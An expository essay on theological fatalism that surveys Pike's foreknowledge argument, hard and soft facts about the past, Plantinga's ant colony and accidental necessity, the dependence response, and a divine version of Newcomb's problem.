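# Hard facts, soft facts and counterfactual power over the past

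## Pike's lawn-mower case and the idea of a soft fact

Theological fatalism is the thesis that if some being infallibly foreknows what a person will do, the person acts by necessity and so is not free. Philosophers and theologians have argued about it since at least the fifth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) opens with an informal version of the argument. Suppose that yesterday a being who cannot be mistaken believed that you would answer the telephone at nine tomorrow morning. You cannot now change what that being believed, since nobody has control over the past. Nor can you make the belief false. So it seems you cannot avoid answering the telephone. The puzzle matters most to people who believe in both an all-knowing God and free will, but it has also attracted many who believe in neither, because solving it requires explaining why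 we cannot control the past.

Foreknowledge is knowledge of an event before it happens, and most of it poses no threat to freedom. A student may know on good evidence which day classes begin, even though she could have been wrong. The threat comes from infallible belief, whether or not the believer has the evidence needed for knowledge. In this debate, a person does something freely only if she also has the power to refrain from it. A being is essentially omniscient if it could not have lacked omniscience, and such a being cannot hold a false belief. The fixity of the past is the principle that nobody can act so that a fact about the past would not have been a fact. Stated without qualification, the principle is false, and much of the debate is about how to repair it.

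### A bad argument and a better one

The simplest argument for fatalism rests on a confusion. Evodius, the worried party in Augustine's dialogue on free choice, reasons that what God foreknew must necessarily come to pass, and asks how the will can then be free. Plantinga (1986), in *On Ockham's Way Out*, follows Thomas Aquinas in finding an ambiguity in that "must". Let K stand for "God knows that Jones will mow his lawn", M for "Jones mows his lawn", and □ for "necessarily". Evodius might mean either of these:

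- □(K → M): necessarily, if God knows that Jones will mow, then Jones mows.
- K → □M: if God knows that Jones will mow, then Jones mows necessarily.

Everyone should accept □(K → M), since nobody can know a falsehood. But Evodius needs K → □M, which does not follow from it. Aquinas uses the example of Socrates sitting. Necessarily, if someone sees Socrates sitting, Socrates is sitting. But Socrates could still have stood up, in which case nobody would have seen him sitting.

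Plantinga finds a much stronger argument in the theologian Jonathan Edwards. Edwards starts from the premise that God's foreknowledge is already in the past. Past events are not logically necessary (Abraham might never have existed), but they are necessary in another sense, because no one can now do anything about them. The medieval philosopher Ockham called this accidental necessity, because a truth can acquire it. If N stands for this necessity, the argument is: N(K); □(K → M); therefore N(M). The necessity belongs to K from the start and passes to what K entails, so the argument does not confuse two readings. Few philosophers have disputed that inference, though Fabio Lampert argued in 2025 that the same pattern yields absurd results elsewhere. Most critics have challenged the premise N(K).

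### Jones and the three powers

The modern debate begins with Nelson Pike's *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action* (1965). Pike credited the problem to the sixth-century philosopher Boethius and argued that a particular set of doctrines about knowledge, omniscience and God implies that if God exists, no human action is voluntary. His aim was to show theologians what those doctrines commit them to, not to prove that nobody is free.

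Pike assumes that whoever knows something believes it and is right. He assumes too that God is essentially omniscient, and that God exists at every time, so that God's beliefs have dates. Now suppose that Jones mowed his lawn last Saturday. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Eighty years before that Saturday, God existed and believed that Jones would mow.
2. If Jones had the power on Saturday to refrain, then he had the power to do something that would have brought it about either (a) that God's belief was false, or (b) that God did not hold the belief, or (c) that God did not exist eighty years earlier.
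3. Nobody can have power (a), because an essentially omniscient being with a false belief is a contradiction.
4. Nobody can have power (b), because nobody can now bring it about that someone who held a belief in the past did not hold it.
5. Nobody can have power (c), because nobody can now bring it about that someone who existed in the past did not exist.
6. So Jones did not have the power to refrain.

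The list in step 2 is exhaustive because, if Jones had not mowed, God's belief that he would mow would either have been false or not have existed. Option (c) is included because, if the person who was God had wrongly believed that Jones would mow, that person would not have been God. According to Fischer (1983), in *Freedom and Foreknowledge*, essential omniscience excludes the power to make God's belief false, and the fixity of the past excludes power over whether the belief existed or whether God existed.

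Pike explained why ordinary foresight does not raise the same difficulty. Suppose that Jones's neighbour Smith also believed, correctly, that Jones would mow. That Smith held the belief and that it was true are two separate contingent facts. Jones can do nothing about Smith's having held the belief, but he can act so that it would have been false. With God, the only contingent fact is that he held the belief, because God's beliefs cannot be false. Pendergraft, in *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion*, puts the contrast in terms of abilities. In Smith's case, Jones does not exercise his ability to stay indoors, but in God's case he could not exercise it, which makes it hard to count as an ability.

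The charge that Pike has repeated Evodius's mistake also fails. He can agree that Jones's mowing and God's belief are both contingent, in the sense that each could have been otherwise. He concludes only that Jones did not have the power to make things otherwise.

### Saunders on acting so that the past would have been different

Saunders (1966), in *Of God and Freedom*, thought Pike had gone wrong over the phrase "bring about". If it means "cause", a power to bring about a different past is absurd, since later events do not cause earlier ones. But Jones only needs the power to do something, namely refrain from mowing, such that if he did it, God would have believed something else eighty years before. This is usually called counterfactual power over the past, and Saunders saw nothing contradictory in it. We allow that Jones can act so that God's *later* beliefs about Saturday would have been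 different, and it is unclear why the date of the belief should matter.

Counterfactual power is also not a power to change the past. To change the past, Jones would have to make it true from Saturday on that a belief which existed until then had never existed, which is nonsense. As Plantinga observes, nobody can change the future in that sense either. If Jones will mow, his staying indoors instead would not change the future, because the future would have been different all along.

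Saunders offers two examples, one better than the other. In one, he decides to skip, rather than run, a moment later. Nobody has drugged or threatened him, and he knows how to run. But by a law of nature, a man in exactly his circumstances who makes such a decision always carries it out. Saunders insists that he can still run. If he did, he would not have decided to skip, or the earlier circumstances would have been different in some other way. On this view, he has counterfactual power over the past, and the example doesn't involve God. But someone who thinks that laws of nature plus the past can take away the power to do otherwise will deny that Saunders can run. Saunders anticipates this objection and replies that the objector treats a man's own decision as something that compels him. He may be right, but his reply defends the view that freedom is compatible with determinism, and the people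 most anxious to reconcile God's foreknowledge with freedom usually have in mind a freedom that determinism would rule out.

The other example is more convincing. Julius Caesar died 2009 years before Saunders wrote his paper. (The correct figure is 2008, as Fischer notes, because there was no year zero, but the wrong one is still used.) If Saunders had not written the paper in 1965, Caesar's death would not have preceded it by 2009 years, and a fact about the past would not have been a fact. Nobody would infer that Saunders was powerless to refrain from writing. The same point applies to every act. If Jones had gone fishing that Saturday instead of mowing, every earlier event would have been followed by his fishing then and not by his mowing.

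So the unrestricted principle that the past is fixed is false. It is less clear how this helps Jones. Counterfactual power of the Caesar kind is very easy to have, since nothing about Caesar himself would have been different. This leaves the question of whether God's belief resembles the 2009-year interval or the stabbing, which Saunders answers rather quickly. He argues that describing an essentially omniscient God as believing that Jones will mow already includes saying that Jones mows.

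In a rejoinder the same year, Pike drew the distinction that the rest of the debate has tried to sharpen. Hard facts about the past are, in his phrase, "over-and-done-with", such as the fact that Caesar died on the steps of the Senate. The fact that Caesar died 2009 years before Saunders wrote his paper was soft until Saunders wrote it, because part of it still lay in the future. Pike said that his principle had never covered every fact about the past, only past beliefs, which he counted as hard. Pendergraft notes that Pike saw he was open to the complaint that he treats God's beliefs as unlike ours in being unable to be false, but as just like ours in being over and done with. Pike answered that if God's beliefs do escape the rule for past beliefs, perhaps they should not count as beliefs.

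### Pike's same-past test

Pike returned to the matter in 1977, this time in terms of possible worlds, that is, complete ways things might have been. Plantinga had argued in 1974 that Jones is able to refrain because there is a possible world in which he refrains, and in which God all along believed that he would. Pike replied that such a world proves nothing about what Jones can do in ours. To establish that someone has a power, one needs a possible world in which the person does the act *and* whose history up to that moment is the same as the actual history. This is surely right about many ordinary powers. A prisoner in chains cannot walk out of his cell merely because there is a possible world in which nobody chained him. (Plantinga later denied that he had meant bare possibility to be enough, and offered examples to show that Pike's requirement is too strong.)

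The test separates Smith from God as Pike wanted. In some possible world with the actual past, including Smith's belief, Jones stays indoors and Smith is wrong. But in any world where Jones stays indoors, an essentially omniscient God believed that he would, so the past of that world differs from ours.

Jones may have the power to refrain in many worlds with many different pasts, and the test only restricts which worlds can show that he has it in a given one. Fischer defends Pike on this point, though Joshua Hoffman read the test as tying Jones's power to one particular history. Fischer requires only that the *hard* facts be the same up to the time of action. Without that restriction, the test would absurdly imply that Saunders had to write his paper, because a world in which he doesn't write it fails to match ours in the 2009-year fact. Pike's case then depends on whether God's belief is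 a hard fact.

### Ockham's distinction and Adams's definitions

In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham had denied something very close to that. He held that some propositions are about the present in both wording and subject matter. "Paul is seated" is one, and once it is true, "Paul was seated" is accidentally necessary from then on, so that not even God can make it false. Other propositions are about the present only in their wording, because their truth depends on the future. Plantinga's example is "Paul correctly believes that the sun will rise on January 1, 2000". The truth of that proposition in 1986 would not make "Paul correctly believed that the sun would rise on January 1, 2000" accidentally necessary in 1987. It would become so only when the sun rose on that date.

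A hard fact about the past is a fact strictly about the past, such as that Paul mowed in 1981. A soft fact is worded as a fact about the past but is also partly about the future. Ockhamism is the view that only hard facts are fixed, and that God's past beliefs about future free acts are soft. An Ockhamist can therefore accept nearly all of Pike's argument but reject step 4, saying that Jones had the power to act in such a way that God would not have held the belief.

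Marilyn Adams, in *Is the existence of God a "hard" fact?* (1967), tried to turn this into a definition. Fischer quotes the two parts of it, which amount to this:

- A statement is *at least in part about* a time T if and only if something's happening or not happening at T, or its being actual or not actual then, is a necessary condition of the statement's truth.
- A statement expresses a *hard fact* about T if and only if it is not at least in part about any time later than T.

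In Jones's case, an essentially omniscient God could not have believed eighty years ago that Jones would mow on Saturday unless Jones does mow on Saturday. The statement that God held this belief is therefore partly about Saturday, so it does not express a hard fact about eighty years ago.

Adams also suggested that God's existence may be a soft fact. This depends on reading "God" as the title of a role rather than the name of a person. Suppose Y fills that role. Y was God eighty years ago only if all Y's beliefs were true, including those about Saturday, and only if Y still existed on Saturday, since whoever is God exists at all times. So "Y was God eighty years ago" is partly about Saturday, even if "Y existed eighty years ago" is not. Pike came to view this version of Ockhamism more favorably than Plantinga's, and Fischer (1986) replied to this change in *Pike's Ockhamism*.

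The definitions fail, however, partly because of what "necessary condition" means. If it means that the statement logically entails the later event, the definition misses the example it was meant to cover. "Caesar died 2009 years before Saunders wrote his paper" entails an interval between two events but not the date of either, so it entails nothing about 1965. "Someone assassinated John F. Kennedy" also entails nothing about any time after 1961, so the definition counts it as a hard fact about 1961, although Oswald had until 22 November 1963 to do something else. Fischer considers a looser reading, on which the later event is a necessary condition if the statement would not have been true without it. This reading handles the Saunders example and perhaps the Oswald one.

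But both readings fail in a simpler case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Fischer. If anything is a hard fact about yesterday, it is that Jack was sitting then. Yet this entails that Jack will not sit for the first time tomorrow. Its truth therefore requires that something not happen tomorrow, so on either reading the statement is partly about tomorrow and does not express a hard fact. Fischer's original examples were a man's existing at a time and a piece of salt's dissolving, but the same argument applies to any fact, so neither reading leaves any hard facts.

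This is a problem for the Ockhamist because it makes Caesar's death on the steps of the Senate soft along with God's beliefs, so a fixity principle restricted to hard facts would apply to nothing. In the 1980s philosophers offered a series of more careful definitions, some so elaborate that critics doubted they still had anything to do with the original intuition. Plantinga proposed avoiding the problem by arguing from the logical equivalence of God's belief and a plainly soft fact.

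### Can a belief be soft?

Fischer also had a more general objection that does not depend on anyone's definition. He asks what makes the clear examples soft. In each one, something in the past stays the same, and the future only settles what it counts as. Caesar's death was one physical process, which counts as a death 2009 years before Saunders's paper only if Saunders writes the paper in 1965. Similarly, one state of Smith's mind counts as knowledge if Jones mows and as a mistake if he does not.

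So Fischer proposes a constraint. God's belief about Jones is soft only if the same state of God's mind would count as that belief if Jones mows, and as a different belief, or no belief at all, if he does not. And this seems wrong about beliefs. If Y's mind was in the state of believing that Jones would mow, and Jones stayed indoors, Y would still have believed that Jones would mow. Y would have been mistaken, and so would not have been God. (Some theists hold that Y could not have failed to be God, and for them that situation is impossible. The constraint can be put without it: in every world where Y's mind is in that state, it is the belief that Jones will mow.)

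One of the Ockhamist's two replies is to accept the constraint and say that God's belief meets it. Hilary Putnam's argument that what a person believes depends partly on her surroundings provides some precedent. If the lakes and oceans had held some other liquid, the state that is now a belief about water would have been a belief about that liquid. Perhaps, then, Jones's future mowing is part of what makes God's state of mind a belief that Jones will mow. Fischer thinks this leaves God with a poor sort of omniscience, since nothing in God's mind would distinguish a world where Jones mows from one where he does not.

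Alternatively, the Ockhamist can reject the constraint and say that God's mind would have been in a different state if Jones had been going to stay indoors. This is the more natural picture of omniscience, but she then loses her analogy. God's belief was supposed to be soft because it resembled the 2009 years and Smith's knowledge, and in neither of those cases would the past have been different in itself. Fischer compares them to the property of being ten miles south of a burning barn, which a man can lose when someone puts the fire out, without anything happening to him. A different state of God's mind, however, would be a real difference in the past.

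This seems to me­re definition-mongers a decisive point, and it does show that softness by analogy is not enough.

Pike's case does not prove that God's belief is a hard fact, because an Ockhamist may still find some other reason to call it soft. Most of the proposed reasons treat God's mind as unusual, suggesting that God's knowledge might be a standing disposition or might not involve beliefs at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these accounts have little to recommend them apart from the wish to escape fatalism. They may not avoid fatalism either, since one can restate the argument for an infallible being who has ordinary beliefs.

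Adams's suggestion about God's existence escapes the constraint, since whether Y fills the role of God really could depend on how Y's beliefs turn out. Fischer replies differently here, arguing that a soft fact can be beyond anyone's control. It is a soft fact about Monday that the sun would rise on Wednesday, but nobody on Tuesday has any power over the sunrise. So even if "Y was God" is soft, Jones may have no power over it, and Fischer thinks a God whose identity depended on whether Jones mowed his lawn would hardly be worthy of worship.

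Michael Nelson gave the Ockhamists a new answer in 2024, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Nelson distinguishes a belief's content (that Jones will mow) from the attitude that makes it a belief rather than a hope, fear or doubt. God has every proposition in mind, so the content is there however the future goes, but whether God affirms or denies it depends on what Jones will do. On this account, God's belief as a whole is soft because the attitude is soft, even though the content is hard.

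Nelson's division of God's belief into a content and an attitude does identify something in God's mind that stays the same whether or not Jones mows, which Fischer's examples had and God's belief appeared to lack. But it is doubtful that the right thing stays the same. Smith's whole belief, including his attitude, stays the same while its truth varies, but God's affirmation itself varies, and affirming seems like the sort of thing that is fixed once it has happened. The division can't show by itself that God's belief is soft, since Smith's belief divides the same way and nobody calls it soft for that reason. Nelson also needs the claim that God's affirmation depends on what Jones will do in a way that keeps it from being fixed, and someone who shares Pike's view of past beliefs will want a separate argument for that.

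## Plantinga's ant colony and power over hard facts

Hard facts proved difficult to define because almost every truth about the past rules out something later. Plantinga thought an Ockhamist did not need a definition, and his 1986 paper contains an argument that does not use one. The paper then describes an ant colony that, if he is right about it, shows that even some hard facts are not fixed.

### An argument that needs no definition

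The argument adds one assumption to Pike's: God exists necessarily, as well as being essentially omniscient. In every possible world, then, God believes all the true propositions and no false ones. Now compare two propositions, remembering that in 1986 the year 1999 was still to come:

- Eighty years ago, God believed that Paul would mow his lawn in 1999.
- Paul will mow his lawn in 1999.

"Eighty years ago, God believed that Paul would mow his lawn in 1999" and "Paul will mow his lawn in 1999" are true in the same possible worlds, so they are logically equivalent. (Strictly, the second should add that there was such a time as eighty years ago, but this makes it no less about the future.) The second is clearly not a hard fact about the past. Plantinga holds that whatever is logically equivalent to a hard fact is also hard, so God's belief cannot be a hard fact either. God's belief threatens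 Paul's freedom only if the mere truth that he will mow threatens it, and few philosophers think it does.

Another version of the argument does not assume God's necessary existence. If God's belief entails that Paul will mow, then "God believed it" is equivalent to "God believed it and Paul will mow", and no conjunction with that second part is strictly about the past. This seems likely to prove too much, since "Jack was sitting yesterday", the counterexample to Adams's definitions, is also equivalent to a conjunction that mentions tomorrow. Plantinga answers in a footnote that the added part must be a clear case of a contingent proposition about the future. That is reasonable, but the argument then relies on our sense of what counts as a clear case as well as on logic.

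The result reverses Pike's view that God's *essential* omniscience creates the problem. For Plantinga, an Ockhamist should worry more about a God who merely happens to be omniscient, because that God's belief would not entail that Paul mows and so would presumably be a hard fact.

*The Compatibility of Divine Determinism and Human Freedom* (Hunt 2002) parodies reasoning like this. The parody assumes that in every possible world God exists and is omnificent, meaning that God causally determines everything that happens. "Adam eats the fruit" is then logically equivalent to "God determines Adam to eat the fruit". The parody then concludes that because "Adam freely eats the fruit" is consistent with "Adam eats the fruit", it must also be consistent with "God determines Adam to eat the fruit". Libertarians cannot accept this conclusion, because they hold that nobody does freely what something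 else has determined them to do.

Hunt argues that "consistent" and "equivalent" shift in meaning. In the everyday sense, Adam's eating does not by itself rule out his eating freely, but in that sense his eating and God's making him eat are different facts. In the technical sense, the two are equivalent because they are true in the same possible worlds. But if God is omnificent in all of those worlds, the claim that Adam eats freely in some world is exactly what is in dispute. Hunt is objecting to a 1997 argument by Ted Warfield, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he makes the same objection to Plantinga. If softness passes between equivalent propositions, then God's having *determined* eighty years ago that Paul would mow is a soft fact too.

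Plantinga could deny that any God is omnificent. But the appeal to equivalence was supposed to show that God's belief is harmless without our having to ask how the belief and the mowing are related. The difference between a belief and a decree here is surely that the decree would produce the mowing.

### The ants

Counterfactual power over the past is not the power to alter or cause it. Linville (1993), in *Divine foreknowledge and the libertarian conception of human freedom*, reports William Hasker's view that causing the past makes sense only if past moments are as real as the present, since otherwise the cause would have nothing to act on.

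Counterfactual power over the past needs no such assumption, and some of it is ordinary. Freddoso (1982), in *Accidental Necessity and Power over the Past*, argued that anyone who takes Ockham's way out should accept that we have power over the past all the time. If David has the power to be in Chicago at noon tomorrow, he also has the power to bring it about that it was always true that he would be there. Plantinga's ant colony example involves much more than that.

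A colony of carpenter ants moved into Paul's yard last Saturday. Its new home is still fragile, and if Paul mowed this afternoon he would destroy it. God, for reasons of his own, wants the colony to survive. As it happens, Paul will not mow, and God knew that he would not. The argument then goes:

1. If Paul were to mow this afternoon, God would have foreknown it.
2. If God had foreknown it, he would have kept the ants out.
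3. So if Paul were to mow this afternoon, the ants would not have moved in last Saturday.
4. Paul has the power to mow this afternoon.
5. So Paul has the power to do something such that, if he did it, the ants would not have moved in last Saturday.

Chaining conditionals like this is not always valid. If Ann won the lottery she would quit her job, and if she quit her job she would be short of money, but it does not follow that she would be short of money if she won the lottery. Here the inference holds, because God could foreknow Paul's mowing only if Paul were going to mow.

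Line 3 is a backtracking counterfactual, a conditional of the form "if something were different now, something earlier would have been different." Here the earlier thing is whether the ants walked into the yard on Saturday. That is plainly a hard fact, because nothing that happens today determines what their walking counts as. So if the argument works, Ockham was wrong to think that all hard facts are fixed.

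But Plantinga asserts line 4 without argument, and a fatalist disputes that Paul can mow. Someone who thinks that hard facts are fixed will reverse the argument and conclude that Paul cannot mow, because the ants did move in and would not have if he were going to mow. So the example gives Pike no reason to change his mind.

Denying that Paul can mow is more awkward for an Ockhamist, who already holds that God's foreknowledge leaves him able to. Suppose that Paul's neighbour Ruth will also leave her lawn alone this afternoon, and that God foreknew this too but does not care about the ants in her yard. An Ockhamist who wants to keep every hard fact fixed has to say that Ruth can mow and Paul cannot. Yet nothing has interfered with Paul or his mower. The only difference is that God cares about the ants in Paul's yard. It is much more natural to say that both can mow or that neither can, and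 if both can, an Ockhamist can't explain their freedom by saying that only soft facts would have been different if they had mowed.

Linville sets out William Alston's objection that Plantinga makes the power to do otherwise too easy to have. Plantinga replies to Pike that God would have believed otherwise if Jones had refrained from mowing, and Alston applies the same reasoning to causes instead of beliefs. Suppose that earlier causes determined Jones to mow. If he had refrained, either the causes or the laws of nature would have been different, so on this reasoning Jones needs only the power to do something such that, if he did it, one or the other would have been different. But Plantinga is a libertarian, and libertarians deny that this power is enough for freedom. Linville thinks that the objection applies to some defenders of foreknowledge but that a better defence can avoid it. That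 defence would have to explain how a past belief differs from a past cause, which is also needed to answer Hunt's parody.

### Two definitions of accidental necessity

If some hard facts are not fixed, an Ockhamist needs another account of accidental necessity. Plantinga first defines it in terms of agents' powers. A true proposition is accidentally necessary at a time if and only if it is impossible for the proposition to be true then while some agent has the power, then or later, to do something such that, if the agent did it, the proposition would have been false.

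Since the definition concerns what is possible, the story of the ants need not be true, only possible. If God has foreknowledge, almost anything of this sort could happen. Perhaps someone will one day face a choice so important that God, had he foreseen a different decision, would never have created Abraham, or would have arranged history without a Peloponnesian War. This is very unlikely but seems possible, so neither Abraham's existence nor the war is accidentally necessary. The same is true of the money in Newcomb's boxes if God put it there. Perhaps a reader of Plantinga's could even act so that Plantinga would never have existed, though Plantinga himself could not. About the strongest contingent truth that is accidentally necessary is that there have been contingent agents, since no such agent could act so that there would never have been any.

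Considering only the powers agents actually have, and not those they might have had, does not help much. We have little idea what God would have done if he had foreseen different choices, so we would rarely have reason to call a fact about the past accidentally necessary.

Still, the past seems closed to us in a way that the future is not. Plantinga suspects that the difference is causal: Paul may be able to act so that the ants would have stayed away, but he cannot now *cause* them to have stayed away. Pursuing this idea would require settling what causation is and whether an effect can precede its cause, so Plantinga instead changes his definition in three steps.

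- **Entailment.** The act must entail that the proposition is false. Paul's mowing does not entail that the ants stayed away, because that also took God's cooperation, so their arrival is accidentally necessary after all. His mowing does entail that God never believed he would leave the lawn alone, so God's belief is not.
- **Basic actions.** "So acting that the ants would not have moved in" might count as something Paul can do, and doing it would entail that they stayed away. The act must therefore be basic, meaning roughly that under normal conditions the agent's trying is causally sufficient for it, as with raising an arm.
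- **Several agents.** Suppose God foreknew that Smith and Jones would not freely cooperate in mowing a lawn. Neither man can do anything alone that entails the falsehood of this, but together they can. The final definition therefore allows for any number of agents, each performing a basic action.

The final definition gives roughly the list that Ockham wanted, which includes propositions about the ants and Abraham but not those about God's beliefs about free acts. But it also includes some propositions that do not belong. If Paul will mow tomorrow, then "Either Napoleon won at Waterloo or Paul will mow tomorrow" is true, and Paul can make it false by staying indoors, since Napoleon lost. But his staying indoors does not *entail* that Napoleon lost, so the definition counts the proposition as accidentally necessary. Plantinga concedes in a footnote that there are counterexamples of this form.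 He claims only that the definition is correct for propositions strictly about the past and, typically, for propositions about the future.

Plantinga's appendix has a stranger case, in which two propositions each count as accidentally necessary but their conjunction does not. The propositions are "Everything Paul believed at noon yesterday was true" and "At noon yesterday Paul believed that Jones would not mow for three days." No act entails that either is false, but Jones's mowing entails that at least one of them is. It is odd that it should be too late to do anything about either proposition but not too late to do something about their conjunction.

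The definition also relies on causation. One could imagine an agent for whom keeping last Saturday's ants away is a basic action today, as raising an arm is for us. The natural reply is that no such agent is possible, because nothing anyone tries to do today could be causally sufficient for what happened last Saturday. But then the ants' arrival stays on the list because nobody can cause the past. The repair restores the list, but the only explanation it offers is the causal one that Plantinga had put aside.

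### A sleeping puppy and a punishment in advance

In 1990 David Widerker used a case similar to the ant colony to argue against Ockhamism. Pendergraft and Coates, in *No (New) Troubles with Ockhamism*, retell it with a puppy asleep in Jones's long grass. God believes that Jones will mow tomorrow and so warns the puppy's owner, Smith, who hears a voice and comes to believe that his puppy is in danger. Each event is a causally necessary condition of the next. If Jones can refrain from mowing, he has power over whether God held the belief, and so apparently over everything it led to. But Smith's forming his belief is a hard fact, so Jones cannot refrain, even if God's belief is a soft fact.

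Pendergraft and Coates reply by asking whether each event entails that Jones will mow. A warning from a God who cannot be wrong does, so the Ockhamist may call it soft. Smith's belief is hard because it does not entail that Jones will mow. But in that case, they say, there is little reason to think the belief would have been different if Jones had refrained, because Smith could simply have been mistaken. They answer Peter van Inwagen in the same way. In his story, God created from nothing in 1900 a monument inscribed with the statement that van Inwagen would lie at 11:46 a.m. on 23 December 2006.

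Pendergraft and Coates's account of Smith's belief is not convincing. The ants' arrival doesn't entail that Paul won't mow his lawn, but God would have prevented it if Paul had been going to mow. Likewise, if Smith would not have worried without the voice, and there would have been no voice without God's belief, then Smith would not have worried if Jones had been going to stay indoors. Pendergraft and Coates object that appealing to God's belief again gives up the attempt to argue without deciding whether such beliefs are soft. But Widerker can grant that the belief is soft and still ask about its effects. The puppy is a serious problem for an Ockhamist who agrees with Pendergraft and Coates that nobody has power over a hard fact. Plantinga, however, can say that Jones has the same power over Smith's belief as Paul has over the ants.

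A case that Patrick Todd published in 2013 raises a difficulty for Plantinga's account. Suppose that God, foreseeing a wrong that you will do tomorrow, punished you for it yesterday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Todd thinks that surely your punishment is a fixed fact about the past and you cannot now avoid the wrong. On Plantinga's final definition, "God justly punished you for what you will do tomorrow" is not accidentally necessary, because it entails that you will do it, but "You were in pain yesterday" is accidentally necessary. Yet if God would not have hurt you unless you were going to do wrong, then, as in the ant case, you can still act in such a way that yesterday's pain would never have happened.

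Most people will find it harder to believe that they have counterfactual power over a pain they remember than over insects they never noticed. The two cases have the same structure, so the punishment may only be more vivid. But the ant example may also have seemed harmless because nobody had much feeling about the ants either way.

### The dependence solution

Todd was arguing against philosophers who think that the explanation of a past belief matters more than its hardness. The best known is Trenton Merricks, who holds that God believed you would do something because you were going to do it, and that the basic question is not whether God's belief is a hard fact. The idea that the action explains the belief goes back at least to Origen of Alexandria in the third century.

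This "because" is stronger than a counterfactual. If you were going to leave the telephone unanswered, God would have believed that you would, and if God had believed that you would, you would have left it unanswered. Both counterfactuals are true, but your act explains God's belief and not the reverse. Todd and Fischer (2013), in *The Truth about Foreknowledge*, doubt that this differs fundamentally from Ockhamism.

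In a later version, Philip Swenson holds that the fixed part of the past is the part that does not depend on the future. Andrew Law, also writing later, would replace the fixity of the past with the fixity of the *independent*. On his view, most of the past is fixed, but only because it does not depend on anything we will do.

This approach has the clear advantage of separating foreknowledge from determinism, which the argument from logical equivalence could not do. In Hunt's parody, God's decree explains Adam's eating and not the reverse, so the decree is fixed and Adam is not free. The same is true of the causes in Alston's parallel. The approach also explains the ant case without a theory of soft facts, since God let the ants in because Paul was not going to mow.

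By the same reasoning, yesterday's punishment is not fixed either. Law (2020), in *The Dependence Response and Explanatory Loops*, defends the solution against Todd with cases of time travel. In these cases, some past facts depend on what a traveller has yet to do, and people may be more willing to accept that the past is not entirely fixed.

Fischer and Neal Tognazzini objected in 2014 that dependence alone does not show that Paul is free. God's belief depends on what Paul will do, but this gives Paul a choice about that belief only if he can do otherwise, and the fatalist's argument is meant to show that he cannot. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Dependence*, Cyr and Law (2020) attribute some of the objections to earlier defenders' vagueness about where the fatalist goes wrong, and they argue that one may assume that both courses of action are open to the agent.

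Finch and Rea, in *Presentism and Ockham's Way Out*, make a similar point on behalf of Ockhamists, who need not prove that anyone is free because they are only answering an argument. (Finch and Rea also argue that Ockhamism is unavailable to libertarians who think that only the present exists.) They seem right about the burden of proof. But a successful defence of this kind shows only that the fatalist has not made her case, and doesn't settle whether Paul can mow.

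In 2022 Taylor Cyr offered a counterexample in which a time traveller knows what an agent will do. The traveller's knowledge depends on the act, but the agent still seems unable to do otherwise. Law replied in 2023 that Cyr had conflated what is open as far as anyone knows with what is open to the agent. He added that the example persuades only people who already think that all past facts are fixed.

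The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a bank's alarm sends its signal back in time, so the police are already on their way because of a button the teller is about to press. It is hard to see how she could refrain from pressing it unless the alarm at the police station had gone off by itself, and an infallible God could not make the corresponding error. But this reasoning holds fixed that the police are already on their way. A dependence theorist will say that if she were to refrain, they would not be on their way, so the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who did not already agree with Cyr.

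### Whether the past has a necessity of its own

Most of these arguments take it for granted that the past has some special necessity, and disagree about how much of the past has it. Linda Zagzebski, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Time* (2024), argues that there is no such thing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, no kind of necessity can have all of these features:

- (a) The past, simply as past, is necessary, and the future, simply as future, is contingent.
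- (b) Some propositions about the past entail propositions about the future.
- (c) Whatever a necessary proposition entails is also necessary.

Let P be a proposition about the past that entails F, a proposition about the future. P is necessary by (a), so F is necessary by (c). But F is also contingent by (a), which is a contradiction. A single example of (b) from any source is enough to derive it, though an infallible foreknower would supply one for every future event.

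An Ockhamist can resist the argument. If "about the past" means *strictly* about the past, Plantinga will deny (b), since he thinks nothing strictly about the past entails a plain truth about the future, such as that Paul will mow. If it also covers soft facts, he will deny (a). Fabio Lampert's 2025 argument gives some reason to doubt (c). The February 2026 revision of the Encyclopedia entry, which Zagzebski wrote with Hunt, cites no replies to the book.

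Zagzebski thinks that when people call the past necessary, they generally mean that nobody can now cause or prevent it. Plantinga's repaired definition relies on much the same idea. Restated in these terms, the fatalist's argument is that nobody can now cause God not to have believed that Paul would stay indoors, that this belief entails that Paul stays indoors, and that therefore nobody can now cause Paul not to stay indoors. This is less compelling than the version about necessity. If Paul goes out to mow, he does it by getting up and starting the mower, and it isn't obvious that he must also be able to cause something in the past.

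## Newcomb's problem with God as the predictor

Paul gains nothing from his power over last Saturday's ants, but in Plantinga's next example the same sort of power would be worth a million dollars. The physicist William Newcomb invented the example, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969.

A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices has put two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The being put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. You know all this. In Plantinga's version, she filled the boxes eighty years ago.

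| | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box got $1 million, while nearly everyone who took both got only $1,000. Two-boxers reply that the million is either in the opaque box or not, and that you get $1,000 more by taking both in either case. Nozick added a friend who can see into the opaque box and who, whatever she sees, must hope that you take both.

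### Evidence and causes

These arguments correspond to two theories of rational choice, which Gallow compares in *Decision and Foreknowledge*. Evidential decision theory values an act by how good you would expect things to be if you learned that you had done it, while causal decision theory values it by how good you expect its effects to be.

Suppose that, whichever choice you make, the probability that the being predicted it is p. If we measure value in dollars, the evidential theory gives:

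- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p is more than 1,001,000, so the being's accuracy, p, need only exceed 50.05 per cent, which is barely better than chance. At 90 per cent accuracy, the expected value is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

*Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig 1987) reports Isaac Levi's objection that a predictor may be right in most of her predictions but wrong about most one-boxers. Suppose she predicts two-boxing for 990 people and one-boxing for 10, and is right about 90% of each group. Then 108 people take one box, and only 9 of them find the million. Nozick's version avoids this objection because he stipulates that everyone who took one box got the million.

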